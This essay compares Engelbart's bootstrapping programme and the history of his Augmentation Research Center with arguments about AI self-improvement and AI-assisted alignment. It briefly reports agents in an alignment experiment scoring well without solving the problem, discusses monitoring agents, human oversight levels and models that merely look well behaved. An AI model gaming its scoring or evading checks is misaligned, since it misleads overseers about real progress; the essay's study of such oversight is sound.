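# Engelbart's bootstrapping as a precedent for AI self-improvement and AI-assisted alignment

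## The three improvement loops compared here

In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) proposed bootstrapping, a research strategy in which a team builds tools for its own work, uses them to build better tools, and repeats the process. Two current arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) involve a similar loop. The first is that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI and so speed up their own development. The second is that AI can do much of the research needed to make stronger AI systems safe. Engelbart's laboratory ran the human version of this loop for more than a decade, so we can check the newer arguments against its record.

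In 1945 Engelbart, then a naval radar operator in the Philippines, read an article by the scientist Vannevar Bush about a desk-sized machine for storing and linking documents. Some years later, according to the Computer History Museum, he decided to build such a system around a digital computer and make it his life's work. His laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute, the Augmentation Research Center (ARC), had 50 people at its peak. It produced the computer mouse and the oN-Line System (NLS), a shared computer system with linked documents and on-screen editing.

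*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines its goal as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. This included finding solutions faster and solving problems that had seemed insoluble. In Engelbart's scheme, the computer was only one part, and even a powerful one would do very little for an untrained user. He listed four means by which people extend their abilities: physical artifacts, the language and concepts they think in, their methods of work, and the training that makes them competent with the other three.

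### One-time gains and compounding gains

An improvement loop is any process whose output makes the next round of the same process more effective. Learning to read is one example. A child who struggles through a first book learns new words and becomes more fluent, so they read the next book faster and learn more from it. The improvement slows over time, so an adult who has read a thousand novels reads the next one hardly any faster.

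Some improvements look like loops but stop after one round. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions to do the same job in less time. If programmers write such a compiler in the language it translates, they can run it on its own code and get a faster compiler. Repeating the step brings no further speedup, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations and so produces the same program, though it takes less time to do so.

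Another improvement loop is the way a programmer builds up a compiler from almost nothing. The tutorial *Compiler Quest* starts with a primitive compiler whose only merit is that it can build itself. Its language is miserable to write in, so the programmer adds a few features, compiles the result, and writes the next features in the slightly better language. Each improvement reduces the programmer's labour in the next round, and that labour is what limits progress in this loop.

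Even when each gain feeds the next, improvement may not accelerate. Suppose the first round makes a team 20% more productive than it was at the start, and every later round adds half as much as the one before. The additions are 20, 10, 5 and so on, and the total never passes 40%. If every round adds the same amount, the team improves steadily. Improvement accelerates from one round to the next only if each round adds more than the last (the ratio of one gain to the previous one is often called k). The length of a round also matters, because a team that completes one a week will be far ahead of a team that completes one a year, even if k is the same for both.

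### People improving their own tools

In Engelbart's loop, a group of people improves both itself and everything it works with. Engelbart and English (1968) wrote in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, "The research group is also the subject group in the experiment". They described ARC as a "bootstrap" group whose assignment was to make itself better at carrying out its assignment, and they already used the word "recursive" for it.

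Engelbart's team tested each change by using it in their daily work. According to his 1968 summary, which the Doug Engelbart Institute reproduces, the experimental system existed for the real-life use of the team developing it, and features were judged by whether they made that team more effective. This test was demanding because the developers had to work with any clumsy tool every day, but people who have spent months on a tool are not its most neutral judges.

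People had to carry out every step of this loop, from noticing a need and writing the program to learning the new commands and fitting them into the way the office worked. Even small devices took time to learn. Engelbart and English estimated that ARC's five-key handset, which let a user type with one hand while the other held the mouse, took about five hours of practice before it was worth using.

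### AI improving AI

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more likely next time. After a vast number of repetitions, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, give it tasks, and adjust it to favour the kinds of attempts that people, automatic tests or other models score highly. Gains in capability increasingly come from this second stage, called post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

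An AI agent is a language model that works in a cycle. As *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes it, the system observes something, such as the output of a program, chooses an action, such as running more code, and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers one question and halts is not an agent, but the same model can do research, including research on AI, if it is given tools, a memory and permission to run experiments.

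Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965. Current writers define the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and Anthropic wrote that it had not yet reached that point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, applies the term far more widely, to cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Some disagreements about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are therefore about what the term means.

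The AI self-improvement loop can run through a whole research organisation of agents, people, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). The same paper cautions that a rising share of AI work in a laboratory does not show that each cycle strengthens the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) represents this link between cycles as a variable, the fraction of each gain that survives the development process and reaches the next system. A laboratory with many people can pass on a large fraction if it evaluates and absorbs the AI's contributions efficiently, while a highly automated one can pass on very little if its outputs keep failing their tests.

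This loop improves the next model, along with the training code and other software around it. Agents and engineers share the work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. An automated reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge. People also review code, choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust, and recognise dead ends.

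Those human steps can become a bottleneck, limiting the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Anthropic reports that this has happened with human code review. If, for example, a change takes six hours to write and four to review, and an agent cuts the writing time to nothing, the change still takes four hours. The whole process is then two and a half times faster, and only faster review can speed it up further. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

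### AI helping to align AI

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because it favours answers that score well, and an answer can score well by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake. Anthropic lists deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (users getting a model past its safeguards) among the common failures.

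In AI-assisted alignment, AI systems do part of the research on preventing such failures. The research aims to improve the behaviour of a model that may be stronger than the one doing the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude devised and tested ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, and a server returned a score for each idea. People chose the problem and the measure of success, and they had to disqualify several entries because some agents had found ways to score well without solving the problem.

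In a later experiment, Anthropic automated more of the checking. A monitoring agent read every method before it was run. In one part of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model.

For this to be a loop, better alignment methods have to produce better alignment researchers. Anthropic suggests that if agents found much better methods for weak models to teach strong ones, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge research that has no automatic score, as is often the case in alignment. So far this is a plan, and the nine agents worked on a problem that Anthropic had picked because it had an automatic score.

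Measurement is also harder here than in capability work. A failed attempt to speed up a program usually shows in its running time, but a model that has only learned to look well behaved can pass a test of good behaviour. The person in this loop therefore has to judge the test as well as the result.

### Two human roles

| | People improving their own tools | AI improving AI | AI helping to align AI |
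|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | The team's ability, with its tools and methods | The next AI system and the software around it | How reliably a model does what people intend |
| Who does the improving | The team | AI agents and engineers | AI agents and alignment researchers |
| Who checks | The team, through daily use | Automated tests, AI reviewers and people | Benchmarks, monitoring agents and people |
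| Where a person must act | Everywhere, including learning the new tools | Choosing problems, reviewing code, judging results | Choosing problems, designing the scoring, looking for cheating |

A process is human-in-the-loop if a person must act, decide or check before the next round can start. All three loops fit that description at present, but the person's role differs. ARC's loop existed to raise the ability of the people in it, so without them it would have had no one to augment. In the AI loops, the person mostly checks a machine's work, and the loop could continue without that check, perhaps faster but with one less safeguard.

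When AI researchers talk about people in the loop, they usually mean people who check the system's changes. Chen and colleagues sort systems by how much of this checking people still do. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person reviews each change. "Human-on-the-loop" means that an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit outcomes and control what is deployed. In a closed loop, the system makes, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed is in the middle category. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, also belongs there. It traces errors and retrains the model automatically, but a new version has to pass evaluation and deployment gates before it reaches customers.

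The distinction matters for the comparison with Engelbart because the two jobs slow a loop for different reasons. People extending their own abilities need time to learn each new tool, while people checking a machine's work need more time to read and judge it as output grows. Easier tools would shorten the learning but might not speed up the checking. Many engineers now do both jobs, directing agents to do things they could not have done alone and then vetting the results. ARC's experience is closely relevant to the first job but only loosely relevant to the second.

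### What one laboratory can show

The evidence for Engelbart's loop consists of reports and papers from the time, later recollections, and histories. The evidence for the AI loops consists of growth models, trials that compare people working with and without AI, experiments on agents, surveys, and figures from AI companies. The company figures come closest to measuring AI's contribution to AI development, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Chen and colleagues add that outsiders can see only what the leading laboratories publish, which leaves the most advanced work the least visible.

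ARC's gifted team spent years building its own tools with government money and did not pull steadily further ahead of everyone else. This shows that building your own tools is not enough to guarantee acceleration, but we can't estimate from a single case how likely ARC's outcome was.

It also cannot separate causes that occurred at the same time. In the Computer History Museum's account, grants began to dry up, new users found NLS hard to learn, and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto hired away some of Engelbart's closest colleagues, all within a few years. There was no second ARC with continued funding or a simpler system for comparison. Some of the witnesses are also close to Engelbart. His daughter Christina Engelbart, writing for the Doug Engelbart Institute, credits the bootstrapping strategy with the laboratory's inventions and attributes the end of its innovation to the loss of funds.

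The largest difference is that ARC's tools left the thinking to people, while an AI agent does some of it. Factors that slowed Engelbart's staff, such as the hours they spent learning commands, may barely affect an agent, but factors that slowed the organisation around them could slow an AI laboratory just as much. ARC's history can suggest which factors to look for, but researchers have to measure the AI loops to find out how much each factor slows them.

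## Engelbart's 1962 argument for augmenting the tool-builders first

Engelbart set out his plan for bootstrapping near the end of his 1962 report, in his recommendations for further research. Earlier in the report, he had argued for the hypothesis that people could become much more effective thinkers by redesigning the means that extend their abilities. He proposed a programme to test this hypothesis, develop techniques for designing better systems of people and tools, and get those systems to people working on society's hardest problems. He saw no particular reason why thinking should not improve as much as travel had since the days of the horse and the sailing boat.

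*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), the published version of the report, leaves out the research recommendations, including this plan. Rowena Swanson of the Air Force's research office extracted the text, a book chapter, from the report.

### The regenerative argument

Engelbart called the loop the "basic regenerative feature" of his programme. His reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

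1. The researchers are developing means to make people more effective at complex intellectual problems.
2. The researchers themselves work on complex intellectual problems.
3. So the means they develop can make them more effective at their own research.

The argument's weak point is that "complex intellectual problems" is a broad category. A system that helps a diplomat compare drafts of a treaty fits the description but may do nothing for someone trying to get a display program to run. Engelbart addressed this by writing that if the team had to concentrate on one tool at first, it should be one whose improvement would really help their own work.

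Even then, the argument shows only that gains can come back to the team, not that the next gain will be as large as the last, which is what k measures. Engelbart relied on a separate claim for that, about how abilities depend on one another. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any printed line into a new draft. The obvious benefit is less retyping, but a writer who can easily rearrange a draft may also start putting thoughts down in any order, keep more elaborate notes, and take on procedures that used to be too much trouble. He complained that most people who first considered computers as aids to thought pictured only a "one-pass improvement". He expected better handling of symbols to produce better concepts, and those concepts to suggest still better ways of handling symbols.

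This is a good reason to expect several rounds of improvement from one invention, but a much weaker reason to expect acceleration. The typewriter was imaginary, so Engelbart had no measurements of the later rounds. He also thought that dozens of disciplines could contribute improvements, and that progress would continue until all of them stopped advancing. Long progress at a steady or falling rate would fit that description just as well.

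### Why programmers came first

Engelbart gave nine reasons for starting with computer programmers, several of them matters of convenience. A programmer can work alone on a realistic problem without a lot of reference material, and already uses a computer. The programmer's material is mostly program code, which has an unambiguous form, so a computer can do useful things with it sooner than with a lawyer's notes.

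The most important reason for the experiment was that a program can be tested rigorously by asking "Does it actually work?" Few other solutions to complex problems can be tested this way. A diplomat's plan may take years to fail, and people may still disagree about why. An experimenter can give a programmer a specification and time how long it takes to produce a working program, with and without the new tools. Engelbart also suggested comparing how quickly someone could understand a complex existing program and find its flaws or rebuild it. (The same property makes programming convenient for training and testing today's coding agents.) The test doesn't show whether a working program is worth having.

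His ninth reason was that the research itself involved designing, writing and modifying programs, so a better programmer would also be a faster augmentation researcher. How much faster would depend on programming's share of the work, since deciding what to build and learning to use it could become the bottleneck. Engelbart wrote that programming ability would be very important to the rate of progress, but he did not estimate how much of the work was programming.

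Engelbart also considered who would use the tools afterwards. He expected programmers to find the new techniques less radical than other people would, because they already had computers and were used to formal methods.

### The plan, stage by stage

The programme would begin with a single activity, A1, to test the hypothesis. In Engelbart's first diagram, the A1 group borrows its subject matter and research tools from existing disciplines, including psychology, programming and industrial time-and-motion study. His next diagram adds a loop connecting the group's output back to its own tools.

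Engelbart wanted to let four to six people, or several groups of that size, work freely on improving their own programming, specifically "the kind that you find you have to do in your research". They would begin with simple operations for composing and changing text, lists and other arrangements of symbols, and work up to programming as a whole. He suggested programs that search other programs to answer questions about them, and descriptive tags that have no effect when a program runs but help a computer find or modify the program's parts. He didn't want to skimp on equipment, because trying a feature was the only way to learn its value.

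Until recently, Engelbart had recommended controlled experiments with specially trained subjects and careful record-keeping from the outset. He now asked only for enough formal method to tell when the group had become more effective and which of two competing innovations was worth more. If no gains were really obvious after a year or so, he thought it would be time to bring in more science.

Engelbart compared this way of working to putting up quick, rough scaffolding. A team that advances quickly can discover that some of its early ideas were wrong before it has spent years engineering them properly. Rough tools also start helping with the harder jobs straight away. This makes sense if the gains are big, but small gains are easy to miss. Six people doing varied work would struggle to notice a tool that made them 5% faster, yet fifteen such gains, compounded, would double their speed. Engelbart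 did propose a small sub-activity to monitor the whole effort and assess its progress, which might have caught some of these small gains.

Once A1 had reasonably verified the hypothesis, Engelbart would reorganise the work into two activities, a division he later extended into general levels of improvement activity. A2, the part "lifting itself by the bootstraps", would build tools for the researchers in both groups and have the best laboratory equipment available. A3 would turn the results into systems for outside users, starting with programmers, either by cleaning up the laboratory model to suit ordinary budgets and workplaces or by redesigning it. Engelbart assumed that A1 would mostly change language and methods and leave the hardware alone. In the second phase, the researchers would know enough to judge which equipment changes were worthwhile.

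A3's first general product would be a basic problem-solving kit and a tool-maker's kit for extending it. Users could adapt the system to their own field and way of working, so some of them would become tool-builders too.

The last activity, A4, was to apply the new techniques to society's most critical problems. Engelbart warned that by then, getting the techniques accepted and applied "might in fact be the most critical problem of all", so he proposed that A3 give A4 special help. Earlier in the report he was more hopeful. He expected competitive people to see demonstrations of greater effectiveness and create a market for radical equipment. In the report's fictional demonstration, fifteen hours of training gives professionals from several fields valuable new abilities, and all of them think the equipment is worth its cost. In theory, A2 could keep improving its tools even if nobody else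 adopted them, but it would still need funding.

### Good's intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) drew on talks Good gave in October 1962, the month of Engelbart's report, and in January 1963. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better than people at designing its successors. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

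Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply that the machine could design a better one, but an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink from one machine to the next, and they might if design gets harder as machines get better. His definition also compares the machine with individual people, whereas engineers design computers in teams. A machine that outdid any one engineer might still need many copies of itself to outdo the team.

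Copies would have been expensive in Good's day. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, and of a whole man, might be possible for about $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

Good expected the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines to be short. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied that if engineers could build one, it seemed fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no blueprint, but guessed that it would be a very large artificial neural network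 that learned partly through positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

### Better tools or a better designer

Engelbart and Good both described a process in which each product helps make the next. Engelbart's process produces a better-equipped team of designers, while Good's produces the next designer.

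Engelbart wanted to improve the combination of a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods. He accepted the term "intelligence amplification" because the combination would show more intelligence than an unaided person could, but he was not trying to increase native human intelligence. Some basic capabilities were fixed by definition, because they were the parts left after researchers had broken a skill down as far as they could usefully change it. In Good's argument the human brain also stays fixed, but after the first ultraintelligent machine, machines do the designing, and their own abilities can improve from one generation to the next.

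Engelbart's account of complicated tasks suggests why this matters so much. A person carries out such a task through many smaller ones, so anything that affects all of them, such as memory or the ability to see patterns, has a compounded effect on the whole. An architect who recalls constraints and compares layouts hundreds of times in a project would benefit from a better memory every time. Engelbart concluded that people should develop these abilities as fully as possible through training and mental techniques, whereas Good's machines could redesign the abilities themselves.

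Engelbart would have said that intelligence was probably not what limited people. To show how much depends on tools, he fastened a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, he had to write larger if he hurried, and copying a passage twice tired his hand and arm. The experiment shows that a worse tool can make the same person much less capable, but not how much a better tool would help.

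The two loops also start under different conditions. Engelbart insisted that nobody had to wait for more intelligent computers or a theory of the mind, because a team could begin with the equipment available in 1962. Good's explosion begins only when a machine surpasses every human designer. Until then, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close cooperation, and he hoped that their feats by about 1980 would attract large grants for further development. Something like Engelbart's programme could therefore lead up to Good's explosion. Current AI development, in which people and AI systems share the work, falls between these two starting points.

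Neither man estimated how long a round would take. In Engelbart's loop, people have to learn each new tool before it can help them, so a round takes at least as long as that learning. He thought people learn in small steps, each depending on earlier ones. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he did not conclude that they would think a million times as fast. The brain does far more at once than any computer of the time could, so he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to work in parallel on a huge scale. However fast the machine thought, any improvement that required new hardware would have to wait for that hardware.

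Engelbart thought A1 could probably "spiral upwards indefinitely", and planned to reorganise it once it had served its purpose. The researchers could also stop at any time, because they carried out every step of the loop themselves. Good named no limit to the intelligence explosion. In his account, people stop contributing to the design, and they keep control only if the machine is docile. Engelbart didn't need that condition because the researchers themselves were being improved.

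### Human-computer partnership as an interim and as a route

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already tried to estimate how long a partnership between people and computers would last. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) conceded that machines alone would probably come to dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, and computers would do the routine work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

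Licklider's evidence that a partnership between people and computers would be worthwhile came from observing his own work in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, or converting other people's data into comparable form. He acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate. If the figure is right, a machine that took over all of this preparation would let him do between six and seven times as much thinking in the same hours, but that gain would happen only once.

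Three decades later, the mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that partnership between people and computers could lead to superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 and would create still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". If the first round of improvement took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit into four years. Vinge also described how this runaway might never happen. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, its performance would level off, leaving very powerful machines that nobody could improve further.

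Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a "much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than the AI projects most people imagined, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. He suggested letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments, designing networks that made groups more effective than their members, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He also suggested direct links between computers and the brain, which went further than Engelbart's programme because the brain would no longer be the fixed part of the system.

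Vinge had hoped that this route would also be clearly safer, but in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly revised version of the essay, he admitted that he could not show it was. He wrote that amplifying individuals could produce "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

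## What happened in Engelbart's laboratory, 1963 to 1977

Engelbart had trouble finding a sponsor for his plan. In 1961 one agency rejected him because it thought Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computing for him to hire capable programmers. Licklider began funding the project in early 1963, after taking charge of computing research at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department.

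Engelbart wanted his own computer, but Licklider asked him to connect a display to a machine in Santa Monica, in southern California, that many users were going to share. Engelbart called the first year very unproductive in his 1986 retrospective, *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*. The small computer at his end of the line cost well over $100,000, and after a crash the user had to reload the program and the latest copy of the work from paper tape. The project survived because Bob Taylor, a psychologist then at NASA, unexpectedly offered more money.

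### What the team built

With funds from both agencies, the team could equip itself and start building its own tools. One of its first experiments, around 1964, compared devices for pointing at text on a screen, including a light pen, a joystick, a knee control, and a wooden block on two wheels that the engineer Bill English had built from Engelbart's sketches. The team measured how quickly people could select text with each device and added a penalty for mistakes. The wooden block, soon known as the mouse, consistently won. For some months the team left the other devices attached so that people could use whichever they liked, and removed them only when everyone was choosing the mouse.

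By 1968 the team had a working version of NLS and six to ten workstations. They improvised the displays by using video cameras to film tiny screens in the machine room and send the pictures to monitors on people's desks. Keeping this equipment running took the full-time work of one and a half people. That December, Engelbart demonstrated NLS for 90 minutes to more than 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco, while colleagues joined by video from the laboratory 30 miles away. Charles Irby, an engineer in the audience, went to the laboratory the next week to ask for work. The personnel department told him there were no openings, but he refused to leave until English came to talk to him, and he went on to work there for seven years.

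Engelbart had expected the demonstration to persuade the whole field to start augmenting people, and was surprised when it didn't. His laboratory kept growing, though the sources disagree about its size. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), a history that draws heavily on the laboratory's internal records, gives a staff of some 30 by 1969, whereas Engelbart remembered about 18. The higher figure is probably closer, because a report from the time, *Computer Augmented Management System Research and Development of Augmentation Facility* (1970), gives about 28 researchers.

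In 1970 the team began using its own electronic mail. Every message also went into the Journal, a permanent archive in which any item could link to a passage in any other. Engelbart had first meant to let people choose whether to record a message, but he expected them to record too little and made recording compulsory. One person could never bring himself to enter a memo. Another, whom Engelbart considered very valuable, objected strongly and may have left sooner because of the rule. After a year or so almost everyone used the Journal routinely.

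The Journal received more than 30,000 entries in five years, or about 24 every working day. That is heavy use for a group of this size, but the staff had no other way to send mail within NLS, so the figure is only weak evidence that they found the archive valuable.

### Whether the staff worked faster

The best example of the loop at work is the move of NLS to a new computer, the PDP-10, in 1970 and 1971. The programmers wrote the new version in NLS on their old machine and translated it into PDP-10 code with a compiler they had built with their own compiler-writing tool. They sent this code over the ARPANET, an experimental network that linked the computers of ARPA's research contractors, to a PDP-10 at the University of Utah for debugging. They did all of this from the same workstations. Engelbart recalled that the job took a remarkably short time, and credited this partly to the network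 and partly to NLS.

This was bootstrapping as Engelbart had planned it, but he gave no figure for how long the move took or would have taken without NLS.

*Working Together* (Engelbart and Lehtman, 1988), which Engelbart wrote with a former member of his staff, describes other tools that must have saved time. At night, a program recompiled any changed code and built a new version of the system if it found no errors. A programmer who saw a procedure's name on the screen could jump straight to its code, change it, and try the new version in the running system. When the project started, most computer users were still working with punched cards and paper tape. ARC's programmers were very likely faster than most others.

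ARC did not find out whether they were getting faster from one year to the next. Bair (1974) wrote in *Evaluation and Analysis of an Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, a study for the Air Force, that ten years of effort had gone into developing the system and none directly into considering its effects. In April 1977, the year SRI (the Stanford Research Institute) sold the project, SRI's *Innovations in Engineering Publications* (1977) was still proposing to test engineers before and after they used NLS, to see whether it was useful to them.

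In 1962 Engelbart had asked for enough formal method to tell when the group had become more effective. ARC measured the mouse carefully, but not the team. Even a rough record of how many working days went into comparable features in 1966, 1969 and 1972 would have helped to show whether each round was making the next one easier. Without such a record, nobody can estimate k for ARC or tell whether the loop's gains were already shrinking, although the histories can show what obstructed it.

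### Hours of practice

The five-finger keyset has the best-documented learning times. Its keys give 31 combinations, called chords, and users had to learn which chord stood for which letter. In *Explorations in the Automation of Sensorimotor Skill Training*, Engelbart and Sorensen (1965) reported on 18 women, all experienced touch-typists, who trained for five days in autumn 1964. Six saw lights that indicated the right keys, six felt puffs of air on the fingers they should use, and six had only a printed code sheet. No method worked better than the others, but feedback on performance helped with all three.

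Engelbart later said that the experiment "blew up" because everybody learned the code too quickly for the groups to differ. He said his children had learned it in less than a week at the age of six. Touch-typists and an inventor's children may not be typical of office workers, however. People could also keep getting faster after they knew the code. Engelbart and Sorensen cited an earlier study by another researcher in which highly trained people were still getting quicker at five-key chords after as many as 11,000 attempts.

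An NLS user had to learn more than the chords. According to *Design Considerations for Knowledge Workshop Terminals* (1973), holding down different buttons on the mouse gave the chords four sets of meanings. Three covered the characters on an ordinary keyboard, and the fourth controlled how NLS displayed a document. A user could display only the first line of each paragraph, only the top two levels of an outline, or only the passages that contained a certain word. An expert could move through a long document quickly this way, but a newcomer first had to learn that these views existed and memorize their codes.

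Bair studied what happened when outsiders tried to learn NLS. In 1973 the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State that helped fund ARC, gave the system to about 20 of its staff. It was the first time anyone had installed NLS for a purpose other than developing it. Almost all of the staff in this part of the laboratory had been to college, and they worked on computer software, so they should have been receptive. After seven months, Bair reported that resistance to learning was higher than expected. People told him that they had no terminal nearby, couldn't remember how to do things, had no manual they could understand, or had too much work. He thought that old habits had to fade before new ones could form.

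The trial had other problems that make it hard to blame learning alone. The users had not volunteered, and their managers had not reduced their workload to give them time to practise. They shared 12 portable typewriter terminals and three displays, and disliked leaving their desks to use one. At least a third spent much of their time programming for a different computer system, without NLS. Bair had a comparison group, but his main controlled measure was an attitude questionnaire, because he assumed that people who found the system effective would come to like it. ARC's report on its work from 1972 to 1974, *Knowledge Workshop Development* (1976), lists him among the laboratory's staff, which makes his unflattering finding about resistance more credible.

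Engelbart never accepted that a tool should be easy to learn. He argued that tricycles are easy to learn and natural to use, but that it is worth spending a few hours learning to balance on two wheels to go so much further. He also pointed out how much people put up with to drive a car. He was still comparing bicycles with tricycles in a 1998 lecture, which Adam Engst's newsletter TidBITS covered in *Douglas Engelbart* (1998). The article adds that chord keyboards never caught on because they require learning.

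His argument works well for people who use a tool all day. If the keyset takes five hours to learn and saves ten minutes a day, they get the time back in 30 working days. But someone who logs in now and then to look up a document, and saves ten minutes a month, would need two and a half years. ARC's programmers used the system all day, while most of the people Engelbart hoped to recruit over the network were occasional users.

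Even ARC's staff had to adapt more than once. Engelbart and Lehtman wrote that bootstrapping caused the team to "constantly undercut our world", because the team replaced its systems just as people were getting used to them. The staff had to learn new roles and methods as well as new commands, and they resisted. ARC brought in psychologists and social scientists to observe and help.

The time a team spends learning new software depends on how often new versions arrive. If each version takes two weeks to learn and one arrives every year, learning takes up about 4% of the team's time. If one arrives every month, learning takes up nearly half. A team like ARC could therefore write new software faster than it could benefit from adopting it.

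### Research and service in one laboratory

In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run the Network Information Center (NIC), a library and directory for everyone on the ARPANET. His staff were not pleased, but he saw it as a way to bring more people into the bootstrapping loop. Researchers all over the country would come to the NIC for documents, start using NLS, and could then help to improve NLS. ARPA gave him little guidance about what it wanted. When he asked the other laboratories, some saw little need for the NIC, and others thought it should lead the development of conventions for the whole network.

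The NIC went online in late 1971. In January 1972 Richard Watson, a senior member of ARC, wrote in a memo that at a recent network meeting he had found ARC and the NIC to be "somewhat of a joke". People kept asking him why he had gone to work there.

Watson explained the underlying problem in another memo, in October 1973, which Bardini and Friedewald quote. A library's users need a finished, stable system, but ARC's research kept changing NLS, and ARC had not designed it for many of the NIC's jobs. The NIC's priorities often came second to ARC's broader goals. The staff also tended to see what network users needed in terms of what NLS could do, and so sometimes misunderstood those needs. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the NIC, replied the same day. She complained that ARC treated the NIC as a "foster child" and that people saw her staff as a nuisance and "system hogs". She asked for equal standing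 within the laboratory.

Serving outsiders also made some of ARC's own tools worse. Engelbart recalled that the team gave up its fast local displays and used the same remote service as its clients, as a matter of principle. The staff lost quick responses and built-in graphics, and had no full replacement for the graphics until 1975 or 1976. The 1962 plan had called for the tool-builders to have the best laboratory equipment available. Sharing the clients' equipment would have taught the team about the clients' problems, but it slowed the tool-builders' work, and the strategy depended on their speed.

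Engelbart accepted all this because he wanted to learn how whole organisations could change along with their tools. In a paper on the Doug Engelbart Institute's website, he argued that this was impossible without a community of real users. In 1973 ARC split its staff into one group for development and another for operations and support. This was a sensible response to Watson's complaint, but it came two years after the NIC opened. By mid-1974 ARC was selling NLS by subscription, mostly to government clients.

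### The staff groups of 1972

Twelve days after Watson's first memo, Engelbart began an experiment on the staff. He divided them into four groups called PODs, each with a mix of ages, professions and jobs, and required everyone to attend for at least two hours a week.

Some of the talk was about raising children, philosophies of life and what the public thought of hippies. But within days of the launch, people were complaining about the laboratory. They said that roles and goals were unclear, that Engelbart worked on ideas alone and then surprised everyone with them, and that ARC was turning into a service operation. Some groups thought the experiment was a great success, and others wanted to end it. Walter Bass, who chaired the committee in charge, wrote in July, "Frankly we don't know what the hell is going on."

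One group had invited Gus Matzorkis, an organisational consultant, to visit in April. His report described a mostly unacknowledged clash of personal values and a habit of going over past decisions. He also thought that Engelbart's relations with everyone else dominated the laboratory more than a leader's relations do in most workplaces. These were one visitor's impressions, but they agree with what the staff had been writing in the Journal. The experiment ended in September, when the report went into the Journal, and Feinler's complaints a year later suggest that it had settled very little.

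### Departures to Xerox

Some of ARC's most experienced people had left before any of this. English and the programmer Jeff Rulifson, who had both been there since the mid-1960s, moved in 1970–71 to Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Taylor, who had been funding Engelbart since working at NASA, was also at PARC, recruiting for its computer science laboratory. According to Fong's *ARPA Does Windows*, a history of government support for personal computing, Taylor offered English the chance to reproduce NLS or something like it. About a dozen members of Engelbart's team eventually moved to PARC. People joked bitterly that ARC was a training programme for PARC, as the Computer History Museum recounts.

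English was an especially serious loss. Engelbart gave him most of the credit for getting things to work, and said of his own attempts to have a workstation built, "I waved my hands and pointed, and somehow didn't make much progress." Much of the progress from Engelbart's bootstrapping also lay in the skills of people who had spent years learning to use and extend NLS. When they left, the laboratory still had the program, but many of the people who knew best how to build its successor were gone.

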